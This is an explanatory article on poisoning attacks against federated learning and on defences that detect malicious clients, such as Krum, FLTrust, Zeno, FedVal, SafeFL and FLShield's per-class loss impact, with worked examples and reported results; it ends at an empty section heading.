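# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning by loss impact and by client alarms

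## Federated learning and the problem of malicious clients

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many devices or organisations, without collecting that data in one place. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones, where the text people type and the photos they take make good training data, but much of it is too private to upload. Google later used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, and Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, also mention credit-risk models at WeBank and a drug-discovery project shared by more than ten pharmaceutical companies. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, distinguish systems of thousands to billions of phones, only a tiny fraction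 of which take part at any moment, from systems of up to about a hundred banks or hospitals, all of which take part every time.

### One round of training

The participants are *clients*, and a central *server* coordinates them. Training proceeds in rounds, each with three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model to the clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each client trains that model further on its own data. It then sends back its *update*, the difference between the model it ends with and the model it received.
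3. The server combines the updates and uses the result to change the global model.

McMahan and colleagues do the combining by *federated averaging*, a weighted mean in which a client with more training examples counts for more. Suppose client *i* holds |D_i| examples and sends the update g_i, and the *n* clients in the round hold N examples between them. The new global model is then

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|D_i|}{N}\, g_i$$

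where *w* is the old global model and α is the server's learning rate. With α = 1 this is the same as averaging the clients' finished models. A client with 300 examples has three times the weight of a client with 100.

The server never sees the data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. It has only a long list of numbers to go on. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of the updates can withstand even one malicious client, and the proof is short. Say the server gives 25 clients equal weight, and an attacker who controls one of them wants the average to come out as some vector U. The attacker sends 25U minus the sum of the other 24 updates. The honest contributions cancel, and the average is exactly U. This requires knowing what everyone else sent, which Blanchard and colleagues grant the attacker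 as a worst case. A less informed attacker can multiply a poisoned update by a large factor, so that averaging does not dilute it. (Researchers call a participant that may behave in any way at all *Byzantine*, a term from distributed computing, and a method that tolerates such participants "Byzantine-robust".)

### Three kinds of poisoning

An attacker can register fake clients or compromise real ones, and can then either corrupt their training data or tamper with their updates directly. For detection, the attacker's goal matters more than the route. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, test three goals and measure each in its own way:

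- An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. For example, every malicious client sends the average honest update with its sign reversed. The measure is *main accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the global model classifies correctly.
- Targeted label flipping makes the model assign one class to another. For example, malicious clients relabel their pictures of coats as shirts before they train. *Source-class recall* is the share of real coats that the model still labels as coats, and the *attack success rate* is the share that it labels as shirts.
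- A backdoor leaves normal inputs alone and gives the attacker's answer when a trigger is present. For example, a fixed pattern added to any picture makes the model label it a pullover. *Backdoor accuracy* is the share of such pictures that get the attacker's label, leaving out those that really are pullovers.

Kabir and colleagues ran all three against plain federated averaging on Fashion-MNIST, a standard dataset of small clothing images in ten classes, with about 40% of the clients malicious. For comparison, they also ran an ideal defence that removes every malicious update and nothing else.

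| Attack | Measure | Plain averaging | Every malicious update removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Main accuracy | 31.56% | 85.41% |
| Coat to shirt | Source-class recall | 36.93% | 81.97% |
| Coat to shirt | Attack success rate | 35.97% | 6.4% |
| Coat to shirt | Main accuracy | 82.87% | 87.76% |
| Backdoor | Backdoor accuracy | 56.15% | 3.03% |
| Backdoor | Main accuracy | 87.07% | 87.72% |

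Only the untargeted attack is apparent from main accuracy. Label flipping reduced the model's correct answers on coats by more than half, but coats are one class in ten, so a 45-point loss there lowers total accuracy by only about 4.5 points. The backdoor changed main accuracy by less than one point. The 6.4% in the last column is the rate at which the model confuses coats with shirts when there is no attack.

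In this literature, "label flipping" refers to two different attacks. *Siren* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for an attack that reverses the whole list of labels, so that in a ten-class problem class 0 becomes class 9, class 1 becomes class 8 and so on. This attack is untargeted and damages every class.

### Why comparing updates goes wrong

If training examples were assigned to clients uniformly at random, every client's data would follow the same distribution and would be called *IID* (independent and identically distributed). Real client data is usually *non-IID* because, as McMahan and colleagues point out, what one person does on a phone is not representative of what everyone does. Experimenters imitate this by splitting a standard dataset unevenly among clients. In one of the schemes that Kabir and colleagues use, the clients fall into ten groups, one per class, and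 half of each client's examples come from its group's class. Guo and colleagues do something similar. Some datasets have a natural split, such as a set of loan records that Kabir and colleagues divide by US state.

The standard defences compare updates with one another, or with a reference, and discard or discount the odd ones out. Three of them recur as points of comparison:

- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of malicious clients to tolerate. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. With 25 clients and *f* = 10, each update's score depends on its 13 nearest neighbours.
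- The coordinate-wise median, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, takes the middle value across clients for each model parameter separately.
- FLTrust, from Cao and colleagues, has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own to get a reference update g_0. Each client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between its update and g_0, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all updates to the length of g_0 and averages them, weighted by trust score.

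Krum's guarantee depends on honest updates being independent draws from one distribution, centred on the true direction of improvement. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a simple example in which it fails even without an attacker. An odd number of clients hold the values +1 and −1 alternately. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum and the median both return +1 or −1, because no client holds a value in between.

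The same thing happens with real models. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 honest clients, no malicious ones, and some digits much rarer than others. When the clients' data was IID, plain averaging, Krum and the median all reached about 98% accuracy. On non-IID data, averaging still reached 98.75%, while Krum fell to 89.90% and the median to 80.36%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits, because these defences had in effect discarded the updates from honest clients who held the rare ones.

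An attacker can exploit this with the *mimic* attack, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. With 5 malicious clients out of 25 and non-IID data, accuracy was 37.33% under Krum and 64.27% under the median, compared with 92.73% under plain averaging. Inspecting a copied update cannot show that it is malicious, because it is an honest update that the server receives several times.

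FLTrust judges client updates against a reference update instead of relying on the majority, so it depends on how well that reference represents the clients. Cao and colleagues report that fewer than 100 clean examples are enough, provided their distribution does not differ too much from that of the overall training data. A toy example with two parameters shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose the server's reference update is (1, 0) and an honest client whose classes are scarce in the server's data sends (−0.2, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is about −0.2, so the client gets a trust score of zero and the server ignores its update. A malicious update of (0.9, −0.5) has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with the reference and gets nearly full weight.

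There are repairs, but they have drawbacks. Karimireddy and colleagues propose *bucketing*, in which the server averages small random groups of updates before it applies Krum or the median. The averages resemble each other more than single updates do, but one malicious client can corrupt its group's average. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, calculate that with groups of two, a rule that could tolerate just under half of clients being malicious tolerates only a quarter in the worst case. Another repair, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with an average over its neighbours. Under the condition Wang and colleagues cite, its benefit for non-IID data holds only when fewer than about one in nine clients are malicious.

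Centred clipping, which limits how far any single update can pull the result, does better. In the experiments of Karimireddy and colleagues, it kept 98.78% accuracy on the non-IID digits and 91.53% under the mimic attack. Wang and colleagues find that it still fails when many attackers send very large updates, and they offer a replacement with a robustness proof that covers non-IID data. Some geometric methods can therefore cope with non-IID data, but clipping limits damage without identifying who caused it. Karimireddy and colleagues also state that they aim for overall accuracy and leave backdoors aside, and the table above shows that overall accuracy reveals little about a targeted attack.

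### Testing what the model does

The other approach is to run a model on labelled examples and see what it gets wrong. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, call such defences performance-based, as opposed to those that use distances or statistics such as the median. Testing performance is useful because a harmless, honest update may look strange, and a poisoned update that ruins the recognition of a class such as coats may look ordinary. Kabir and colleagues' test of FLTrust against the coat-to-shirt attack illustrates the second case. Recall on coats ended at 59.69%, compared with 36.93% for plain averaging and the 81.97% that perfect removal would have given.

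One version of this idea scores updates by the change they cause in *validation loss*, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are on examples held back from training. FLShield does this separately for each class, using a score called loss impact per class, so that an average over ten kinds of clothing does not hide worse predictions for coats. Clients test the updates because FLShield's designers, Kabir and colleagues, doubt that a server can collect data that represents all of its clients.

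In Siren, each client holds back a little of its own data, tests the global model on it at the start of a round, and sends the server a one-bit alarm if the model does too poorly. Guo and colleagues call this *proactive*, in contrast to defences that run only on the server, where honest clients "passively accept" a corrupted global model once an attack has succeeded. Clients can raise an alarm only after the server has built and sent out the model, so *proactive* does not mean that Siren stops an attack before it corrupts the model. After an alarm, the server must still work out which clients are responsible.

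Testing how an update changes the model's behaviour does not solve the non-IID problem. An honest client with mostly images of coats may send an update that makes the model worse at recognising boots, and a client that tests on mostly coats may never notice the change. It is also unclear which test results to believe, because the attacker may control some of the testers.

### Counting the errors

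A defence of either kind can make two mistakes. It can exclude an honest client, a *false exclusion*, or accept a malicious one, a *missed attacker*. Kabir and colleagues report two rates that capture them. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of malicious updates that the defence excludes, and the *true negative rate* (TNR) is the share of honest updates that it accepts. "Positive" here means malicious, as in a medical test. The following made-up round has 25 clients, 10 of them malicious:

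| | Excluded | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients | 9 | 1 (missed attacker) | 10 |
| Honest clients | 3 (false exclusions) | 12 | 15 |

The TPR is 9/10, or 90%, and the TNR is 12/15, or 80%. Kabir and colleagues average both rates over all rounds of training. With ten malicious clients, a TPR of 90% therefore means about one malicious update gets through per round, not necessarily from the same client each time.

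Some papers instead report the false positive rate, which is 1 − TNR (here 20%), and the false negative rate, which is 1 − TPR (here 10%). If an author counts honest clients as the positives, these two rates swap, so comparing numbers between papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

Detection accuracy, the share of all clients that the defence classifies correctly, is harder to use. With 10 malicious and 15 honest clients, it equals 0.4 × TPR + 0.6 × TNR, or 84% in the example. But a defence that accepts all 15 honest clients and catches only 6 of the 10 malicious ones also scores 84%, and one that accepts every client scores 60%. A reader who knows the share of malicious clients can calculate accuracy from TPR and TNR, but can recover the two rates from accuracy only if the paper also reports one of them.

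## Scoring updates by their effect on validation loss

A server that holds its own labelled examples can measure an update's effect by comparing the global model's validation loss with and without the update. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, built two defences on this comparison and tested them against their own attacks. They adapted the idea from RONI and TRIM, which delete training examples that make a model worse in centralised training. A federated server has no training examples to delete, so their defences delete updates instead.

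### Removing the worst clients

*Loss-function-based rejection* (LFR) adds four steps to each round:

1. The server combines all the updates with its usual aggregation rule, such as Krum or the median, and computes the loss L_A of the resulting model on its validation data.
2. For each client *i*, it repeats the aggregation without that client's update and computes the loss L_B of that model.
3. The client's loss impact is L_A − L_B. A positive value means harm, because the model is worse with the client than without it.
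4. The server removes the *c* clients with the largest loss impact and aggregates the rest.

*Error-rate-based rejection* (ERR) is the same procedure with the share of misclassified validation examples in place of the loss.

Suppose the loss with all five clients is 0.90. Without client 4 it is 0.60, and without any one of the others it is between 0.91 and 0.95. Client 4 therefore has a loss impact of +0.30, while the others have small negative impacts. With *c* = 1, the server correctly removes client 4. With *c* = 2, it also removes an honest client whose update was improving the model.

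The method therefore needs clean validation data at the server and a good upper bound, *c*, on the number of attackers. If *c* is too low, the server fails to exclude some attackers, and if *c* is too high, it excludes honest clients in every round.

Fang and colleagues tested both defences on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 validation images. The attackers designed their updates to defeat one aggregation rule, which was not always the one the server used. The trimmed mean, one of these rules, drops the highest and lowest values of each model parameter and averages the rest. The table gives the global model's error rate on test images.

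| Server's rule | Rule the attack targets | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Attack, ERR | Attack, LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Median | Trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |
| Krum | Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |

LFR completely undid the trimmed-mean attack under two of the rules. In other cases, rejecting updates made the model worse than keeping every update, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest updates. ERR did worse than LFR overall, perhaps because the error rate is a coarser measure than the loss. On 100 images, the error rate moves in steps of one percentage point, and one client in a hundred often changes no prediction, while the loss reflects much smaller changes.

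The failure with Krum probably has a different cause. The attackers send nearly identical updates, so if the server leaves out one update, Krum can pick another, and the loss barely changes. Leaving out one client at a time can miss any group of attackers whose updates are interchangeable.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, had already described a score that avoids this problem, because it tests each client's contribution alone. Their clients send a gradient *u*, and the server would subtract γ*u* from the current model *x*, where γ is the learning rate. The score is

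$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

f_r is the mean loss on a few examples. The server draws a new set each round after the gradients arrive, so attackers cannot prepare for them. A positive difference in loss means improvement, the opposite of LFR's sign convention. The last term, with a small constant ρ, penalises large gradients, because a faulty gradient does less harm when it is small and honest gradients cancel it more easily. The server drops the *b* gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest, where *b* must be at least the number of faulty clients.

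This works even when most clients are faulty. If 12 of 20 clients are faulty and *b* = 12, the server keeps the eight gradients with the best scores. Adding faulty gradients to a ranked list of the eight honest ones cannot lower the score at any rank. Each gradient the server keeps therefore scores at least as well as the honest one that would otherwise have held its rank. The server can keep a malicious gradient only if it is about as useful as an honest one, at least on the server's examples.

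The argument by Xie and colleagues depends on their assumption that the server's loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss over all the data. In one setting they consider, the server holds the entire dataset and hands out parts of it to volunteers, whereas federated learning is meant to avoid storing all the data in one place.

They tested Zeno on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients and only four examples per round to score updates. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only method compared that did not diverge. It still made reasonable progress when clients held different data, while Krum did much worse. The proof requires only one honest client, but Zeno tolerates a malicious majority only if the server sets *b* high enough to allow for one.

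### Doing without the number of attackers

Setting *c* or *b* is harder when only some clients take part in each round. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) points out that random selection can put far more attackers into one round than their overall share suggests. Suppose 8 of 40 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. On average two of the ten are malicious, but about one round in eleven contains four or more. To be safe in those rounds, the server has to remove four clients every time, and in most rounds at least two of the four are honest. If it always removes the clients that score worst on its data, clients with unusual data may never contribute.

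FedVal replaces the cut-off with weights. The server computes every client model's loss separately for each class and compares it with the average over clients. For a client *d* and *K* classes, the score is

$$S_d = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\max\left(1,\left(\frac{\bar L_k}{\bar L_{\text{avg}}}\right)^{s_2}\right)\cdot\frac{s_1\,(\bar L_k - L_{k,d})}{\text{MAD}_k} + C s_1\right]$$

L_{k,d} is the client's loss on class *k*, and L̄_k is the average client's loss on that class. If L̄_k − L_{k,d} is positive, the client does better than average. The server divides this difference by MAD_k, the mean absolute deviation of the losses, so that the same difference counts for more where losses are usually close together. The constant C·s_1 gives an average client a positive score. Valadi and colleagues set both C and s_1 to 3, and they add a similar term for overall loss.

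The factor with the maximum gives more weight to classes on which the models do badly. If the average loss is 1.2 on one class and 0.8 over all classes, and s_2 is 3, the factor is 1.5³, or about 3.4. A client that beats the average by one MAD on this class gains about 10 points, compared with 3 for the same advantage on an easier class. Each round, the server tries several values of s_2 and keeps the one that gives the lowest validation loss. It then averages the updates, weighting each in proportion to its client's score.

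The terms can also represent groups other than classes. In an experiment on US census data, Valadi and colleagues added terms for recall within demographic groups, and recall for under-represented groups was 50%, compared with 19% under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters with one writer per client, accuracy on the rarer lowercase letters rose from 32% to 53%. They also removed two of CIFAR-10's ten classes from 70% of the clients, and most methods then scored close to zero on those classes. FedVal learned them, and LFR did so to some extent, presumably because clients with all ten classes had lower losses and LFR removed them less often.

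FedVal still trained a usable CIFAR-10 model with 80% of clients malicious, while LFR and multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, had already failed at 40%. FedVal compares each client's loss with the average, which helps to explain this result. When most clients send ruined models, the average loss is high, and the few honest clients have much lower losses.

The average is also a weak point, since one malicious client could send a model bad enough to raise the average loss and make its mildly poisoned partners look good. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it mostly irrelevant for classification, because classification losses are bounded. That is doubtful in general. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper bound in principle, so the server would have to impose one.

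Two methods from August 2025, both by a group around Emmanouil Kritharakis in Athens, still simply accept or reject each client, but use the losses to decide how many to reject. In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) compute each client model's loss on the server's data and split the losses into two clusters with 2-means. This algorithm starts with the lowest and highest losses as centres, assigns every other loss to the nearer centre, and adjusts the centres. The server averages the models in the low-loss cluster.

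They say the method needs only an honest server and one honest client. Their argument closely resembles Zeno's. If the server took the model with the lowest loss, that model would do at least as well on the server's data as any honest one. If the loss on the server's data is always within δ of the true loss, the chosen model's true loss is at most 2δ above the honest average, with one δ from converting the chosen model's loss and one from converting the honest losses. But this sketch applies to a server that keeps a single model, and the actual method averages a whole cluster. The group later wrote that the method's guarantee requires a known lower bound on the number of honest clients.

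The tests used ten clients, five of them malicious, with IID data. Accuracies are averaged over the rounds after the attack began. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 64.9% under label flipping (the version that reverses the whole list of labels), compared with 67.0% without an attack and 31.8% for plain averaging under attack. Multi-Krum did equally well there, at 65.1%, but fell to 43.1% on Fashion-MNIST, where clustering kept 88.7%. Multi-Krum also had the advantage of knowing the true number of attackers. The server had a generous amount of data, scoring the CIFAR-10 models on 5,000 images, as many as each client had for training.

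Splitting losses into two clusters has drawbacks that hardly show up in tests on IID data. The algorithm always forms two groups, so the server excludes some clients even when all are honest. This matters little when clients are similar, and accuracy without an attack was within half a point of plain averaging. With non-IID data, the excluded clients could be the ones with rare classes. An attacker can also distort the split by having one client submit an update with an extreme loss. If the losses are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 1.5 and 50, the client with a loss of 50 forms its own cluster, and the suspicious one at 1.5 is grouped with the honest clients. Kritharakis and colleagues do not test this, since they assume that malicious clients act independently.

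FedGreed, which Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, describe, was tested on non-IID data.

 The server again ranks the client models by their loss on its trusted data, but then it builds the new global model step by step:

1. It starts with the lowest-loss model.
2. It averages in the next model on the list and computes the loss of the result.
3. If the loss has fallen, it keeps the result and moves on to the next model. Otherwise it stops and discards all the remaining models.

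The result does at least as well on the server's data as the best single model, and therefore as the best honest one. The experiments again used ten clients, of which 3, 5 or 8 were malicious, and two degrees of non-IID data. The table gives FedGreed's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack began.

| Client data | Attack | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 8 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly skewed | Label flipping | 63.2% | 61.6% | 52.5% |
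| Mildly skewed | Random noise | 63.4% | 61.6% | 32.8% |
| Strongly skewed | Label flipping | 43.5% | 37.6% | 17.4% |
| Strongly skewed | Random noise | 10.2% | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Without an attack, accuracy was about 65% on mildly skewed data and 50% on strongly skewed data. The claim of working with 80% malicious clients is therefore reasonably well supported for label flipping on mildly skewed data, where multi-Krum scored 6.3%. On strongly skewed data, three clients that added noise were enough to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing among ten classes. FedGreed was also weak in the same setting on Fashion-MNIST, where it scored 19.4% and multi-Krum scored 79.8%.

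Kritharakis and colleagues explain that an honest client with very skewed data may produce a model that performs poorly on the server's balanced data, so a noisy malicious model can have a similar loss and rank first. "At least as good as the best honest model" is a weak guarantee when no honest model performs well on its own. Strongly skewed data is common in federated learning, although they call the vulnerability rare.

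### Doing without clean data

All these methods need clean, representative examples at the server. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, which tries to replace them with 100 synthetic examples constructed from the sequence of past global models. The synthetic examples need not look like the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models have different losses on them.

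For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the client models by similarity, aggregates only the largest group, and stores each resulting global model. It then picks two stored models 15 rounds apart, trains the earlier one on the synthetic examples for 15 steps, and measures the result's distance from the later one. It adjusts the examples and their labels to reduce that distance, and repeats the whole procedure thousands of times with different pairs. If this succeeds, training on the synthetic examples changes a model in roughly the same way as training on the clients' data did.

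From then on, the server computes each client model's loss on the synthetic examples and selects clients in one of two ways. SafeFL-ML keeps the models whose loss is no higher than the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. SafeFL-CL clusters the losses and keeps the largest cluster. Both variants depend on an honest majority in the early rounds, when the server can judge models only by their similarity. If attackers corrupt the stored models, they also corrupt the synthetic examples that the server later uses to evaluate clients.

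Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets with 100 to 400 clients, 30% of them malicious, and mostly with artificially non-IID data. The table shows the range of detection accuracy across the five datasets. For comparison, accepting every client would score 70% in every row with an attack.

| Attack | SafeFL-ML | SafeFL-CL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92–99% | 98–100% |
| Trim (the trimmed-mean attack of Fang and colleagues) | 89–94% | 96–100% |
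| Scaling (a backdoor) | 91–100% | 94–100% |
| DBA (a distributed backdoor) | 94–100% | 98–100% |
| Trim and DBA together | 91–100% | 96–100% |
| Scaling and DBA together | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| Adaptive | 89–98% | 94–97% |

The figures in the SafeFL-ML column cannot be right if the experiments used the rule that Dou and colleagues describe, which marks half of the clients as suspicious in every round. With 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, that rule can at best exclude all 30 attackers and 20 honest clients, which is an accuracy of 80%. Without an attack, its accuracy should be about 50%.

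Dou and colleagues count malicious clients as positives, but their error rates match their accuracies only if the false positive and false negative columns are swapped. For example, they report a false positive rate of 100%, a false negative rate of 0% and an accuracy of 70% for one competing method. Those error rates would mean that the method excluded every honest client and caught every attacker, which would give an accuracy of 30%. Accepting every client would give 70%. With the columns swapped, SafeFL-CL excluded 6% of honest clients and missed 3% of attackers on CIFAR-10 under the adaptive attack.

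The results for SafeFL-CL have no such contradiction, but they depend on the clustering algorithm and the number of synthetic examples. On CIFAR-10, using a different algorithm to cluster the losses lowered accuracy under the Trim attack from 100% to 70%, no better than accepting every client. Accuracy under the combined Trim and DBA attack was 72% with ten synthetic examples, compared with 98% with 150. The adaptive attack comes from a 2021 paper that predates SafeFL, so it was not designed against SafeFL. An attacker who optimised updates for a low loss on the synthetic examples might do better. Dou and colleagues also warn that storing many global models and building data from them could expose information about the clients' own data.

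*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, January 2026) describes a method that needs no server data. Each client reports its own training loss along with its update. The server calculates the change in the reported loss since the previous round, as a fraction of the earlier value. It flags a client if the change is very large, or if it is very small while the loss is still high. The server then reduces the weight of the flagged client's updates for a fixed number of rounds, and restores full weight if the client isn't flagged again in that time.

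This method assumes that a malicious client will report a suspicious loss, but the client doesn't have to, because the server cannot check the number. A client can send a poisoned update and report losses of 0.50, 0.46 and 0.43, like an honest client whose training is going well. The method could still catch faulty equipment or a careless attacker.

The experiment does not test this case. It used MNIST, five clients with non-IID data, and one malicious client that altered the loss it reported. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 84% with the defence and 41% with plain averaging. But plain averaging ignores reported losses, so a false report cannot harm it. Something else must have lowered its accuracy to 41%. Bhaskar and colleagues do not say what, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the defence.

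### Damage that an overall loss can hide

LFR, Zeno, loss-based clustering, FedGreed and SafeFL reduce an update to one overall loss. With ten equally common classes, that loss is the average of the ten class losses, so gains in some classes can cancel harm in another. For example, an update might raise the loss on coats from 0.40 to 1.00 and lower the loss on each of the other nine classes by 0.07. The overall loss changes by (0.60 − 0.63)/10, or −0.003. LFR would count this update as slightly helpful, even though it makes the model much worse at recognizing coats.

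It is less clear how often this happens in practice. When Valadi and colleagues had 10% or 20% of clients relabel horses as deer, LFR protected the model almost as well as FedVal did. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so damage to one class can show up in the overall loss even when it hardly affects overall accuracy. A small increase in loss is easier to miss when honest clients' losses already vary widely because of non-IID data. Targeted damage also takes more data to detect. FedVal needed one validation example per class to withstand an untargeted attack, but about 7.5 per class for the horse-to-deer attack.

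Computing losses by class helps, but how the server uses them also matters. FedVal adds its class scores into one total, so a client can still offset harm to one class, such as coats, with gains in others, although the weighting makes this harder. FLShield keeps the loss impact for each class separate.

Backdoors are a different problem because clean validation examples do not contain the trigger, and splitting the loss by class does not change that. SafeFL-CL's high detection rates suggest that common backdoor attacks also change a model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, which the defence can detect. An attacker who keeps that change small would be harder to detect. In *SecureFed*, Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues (2025) combine validation loss with the update's size and how unusual it looks, but they tested the combination only on single-class label flipping with IID data, so it is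 unknown whether the extra measures would expose a backdoor.

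## Loss impact per class

FLShield makes the same before-and-after comparison as Zeno, but separately for every class, and on clients' data instead of the server's. The clients that do the testing are *validators*. Each one holds back some labelled examples from its own training. Kabir and colleagues define the *loss impact per class* (LIPC) of a model *E*, as measured by validator *v* on class *i*, as

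$$\text{LIPC}_i(E, v) = \frac{1}{|D_{v,i}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{v,i}}\left[\ell(G;x,y) - \ell(E;x,y)\right]$$

D_{v,i} is the set of the validator's examples of class *i*, and *G* is the previous round's global model. The loss ℓ is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct label. If *G* gives the correct label for a picture of a coat a probability of 70% and *E* gives it 75%, the loss falls from 0.357 to 0.288, so the picture's value in the mean for coats is +0.069. As in Zeno, positive values mean improvement and negative values mean harm.

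Each representative model blends several clients' updates. With ten classes, a validator reports ten numbers for each model, one per class. The server discards reports that look false, averages the rest class by class, and takes the lowest of the ten averages as the model's score. It then ranks the models by score and keeps the top half.

### Why the score takes this form

Kabir and colleagues use a difference because each round of federated learning makes a small change to a model that already works to some extent. A raw loss therefore mostly reflects how good the global model was before the round and how hard the class is. Suppose every model has a loss of about 0.80 on shirts, which look like other tops, and about 0.05 on trousers. If the server looked for each model's worst class by raw loss, it would always pick shirts and overlook an attack that raised the loss on trousers to 0.45.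 The difference for trousers would be −0.40, which would expose the attack. Subtraction also removes some of the random variation due to which examples a validator holds, because the validator tests both models on the same ones.

The reason for taking the minimum is that an attacker can compensate for damage to one class. In this example, a poisoned model makes coats worse and improves the other nine classes twice as much as an honest model does:

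| | Honest model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| LIPC on coats | +0.06 | −0.40 |
| LIPC on each of the other nine classes | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| Mean over the ten classes | 0.060 | 0.068 |
| Minimum over the ten classes | 0.06 | −0.40 |

The mean ranks the poisoned model first. An improvement of more than about 0.11 in each of the other classes would be enough to do this, and an attacker with plenty of clean data for those classes might achieve it. Improvements in the other classes can't raise the minimum. An untargeted attack also lowers the minimum because it makes most or all classes worse, so the server can use the minimum without first identifying the type of attack.

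Scoring by the minimum can also penalise honest clients. A client with no pictures of boots may send an update that makes the model slightly worse on boots, and that class alone then determines its score. This is one reason to blend updates before testing them. When Kabir and colleagues had validators test the clients' own models, the defence failed. They attributed this to models trained on one client's data generalising less well.

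The minimum is also sensitive to noise. If the ten class averages have independent random errors of similar size, the lowest of ten equal classes will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low. This bias affects every model in much the same way, so it may not change the ranking much, but it can hide small differences between models. Averaging over validators before taking the minimum reduces the problem, because each class average then uses many more examples.

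### Minimum against mean

Kabir and colleagues provide some evidence on how often gains in some classes hide harm in another. They replaced the minimum with the mean and left the rest of FLShield unchanged. They used CIFAR-10, and the attackers relabelled automobiles as trucks.

| Score | Source-class recall | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over classes | 83.60% | 100% | 86.67% |
| Mean over classes | 73.00% | 80.60% | 73.73% |

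In the main comparison on the same dataset, recall on automobiles was 50.65% under plain averaging and 83.60% when an ideal defence removed every malicious update. The mean therefore gave a fair amount of protection, and the minimum did as well as perfect removal. This fits Valadi and colleagues' finding that LFR, which uses a single overall loss, worked quite well against attackers who relabelled horses as deer. An average often reveals targeted damage, but it is not a reliable test for it.

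The detection rates fit a round with 25 clients, 10 of them malicious, in which the server keeps 13 updates. With the mean, it accepts about 2 malicious updates and 11 honest ones. With the minimum, all 13 are honest, which is 86.67% of the 15 honest updates and the maximum possible. Because the server keeps a fixed number of updates, each malicious one it accepts replaces an honest one.

### Loss against accuracy

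Accuracy per class would be easier to interpret than loss per class. Kabir and colleagues tried using the change in accuracy on each class instead of the change in loss, again with automobiles relabelled as trucks on CIFAR-10.

| Measure for each class | Source-class recall | Malicious representative models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 88.66% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 25.34% | 26% |

Accuracy changes only when the model's first choice changes. If the probability a model gives to a picture's correct label falls from 90% to 55%, its answer is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but its loss on that picture rises from 0.11 to 0.60. One round of poisoning may only lower probabilities in this way, without changing any answers. The next round starts from the weakened model, and after several rounds the answers begin to change.

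As with ERR, small samples make this worse. With 30 examples per class, the most that FLShield's validators use, accuracy moves in steps of 3.3 percentage points, so many models will show no change in their worst class and the server will have no good way to rank them. Kabir and colleagues also plotted scores under a backdoor attack and found that accuracy did not separate malicious representative models from honest ones.

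The recall figures need some caution, and the acceptance rates are better evidence that loss is the better measure here. The accuracy-based version accepted only about a quarter of the malicious models, yet its recall of 25.34% is about half of what plain averaging achieved in the main comparison while accepting every malicious update. Recall with the loss-based score also differs by five points between this test and the previous one, although both used the same dataset, attack and defence. Kabir and colleagues warn that recall depends on more than detection, such as which honest updates the server selects.

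Accuracy can still be good enough when the signal is strong. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) has every client report the global model's accuracy on the client's own data, and the server accumulates evidence against attackers over many rounds. The attackers swap all ten labels in pairs and, in the basic setting, measure accuracy against the swapped labels. On moderately uneven CIFAR-10 data, even raw accuracy reports were enough to exclude every attacker. But those clients held between 1,244 and 4,835 examples each, whereas FLShield has to judge the effect of a single round's updates on at most 30 examples per class from each validator.

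### Validators with different data

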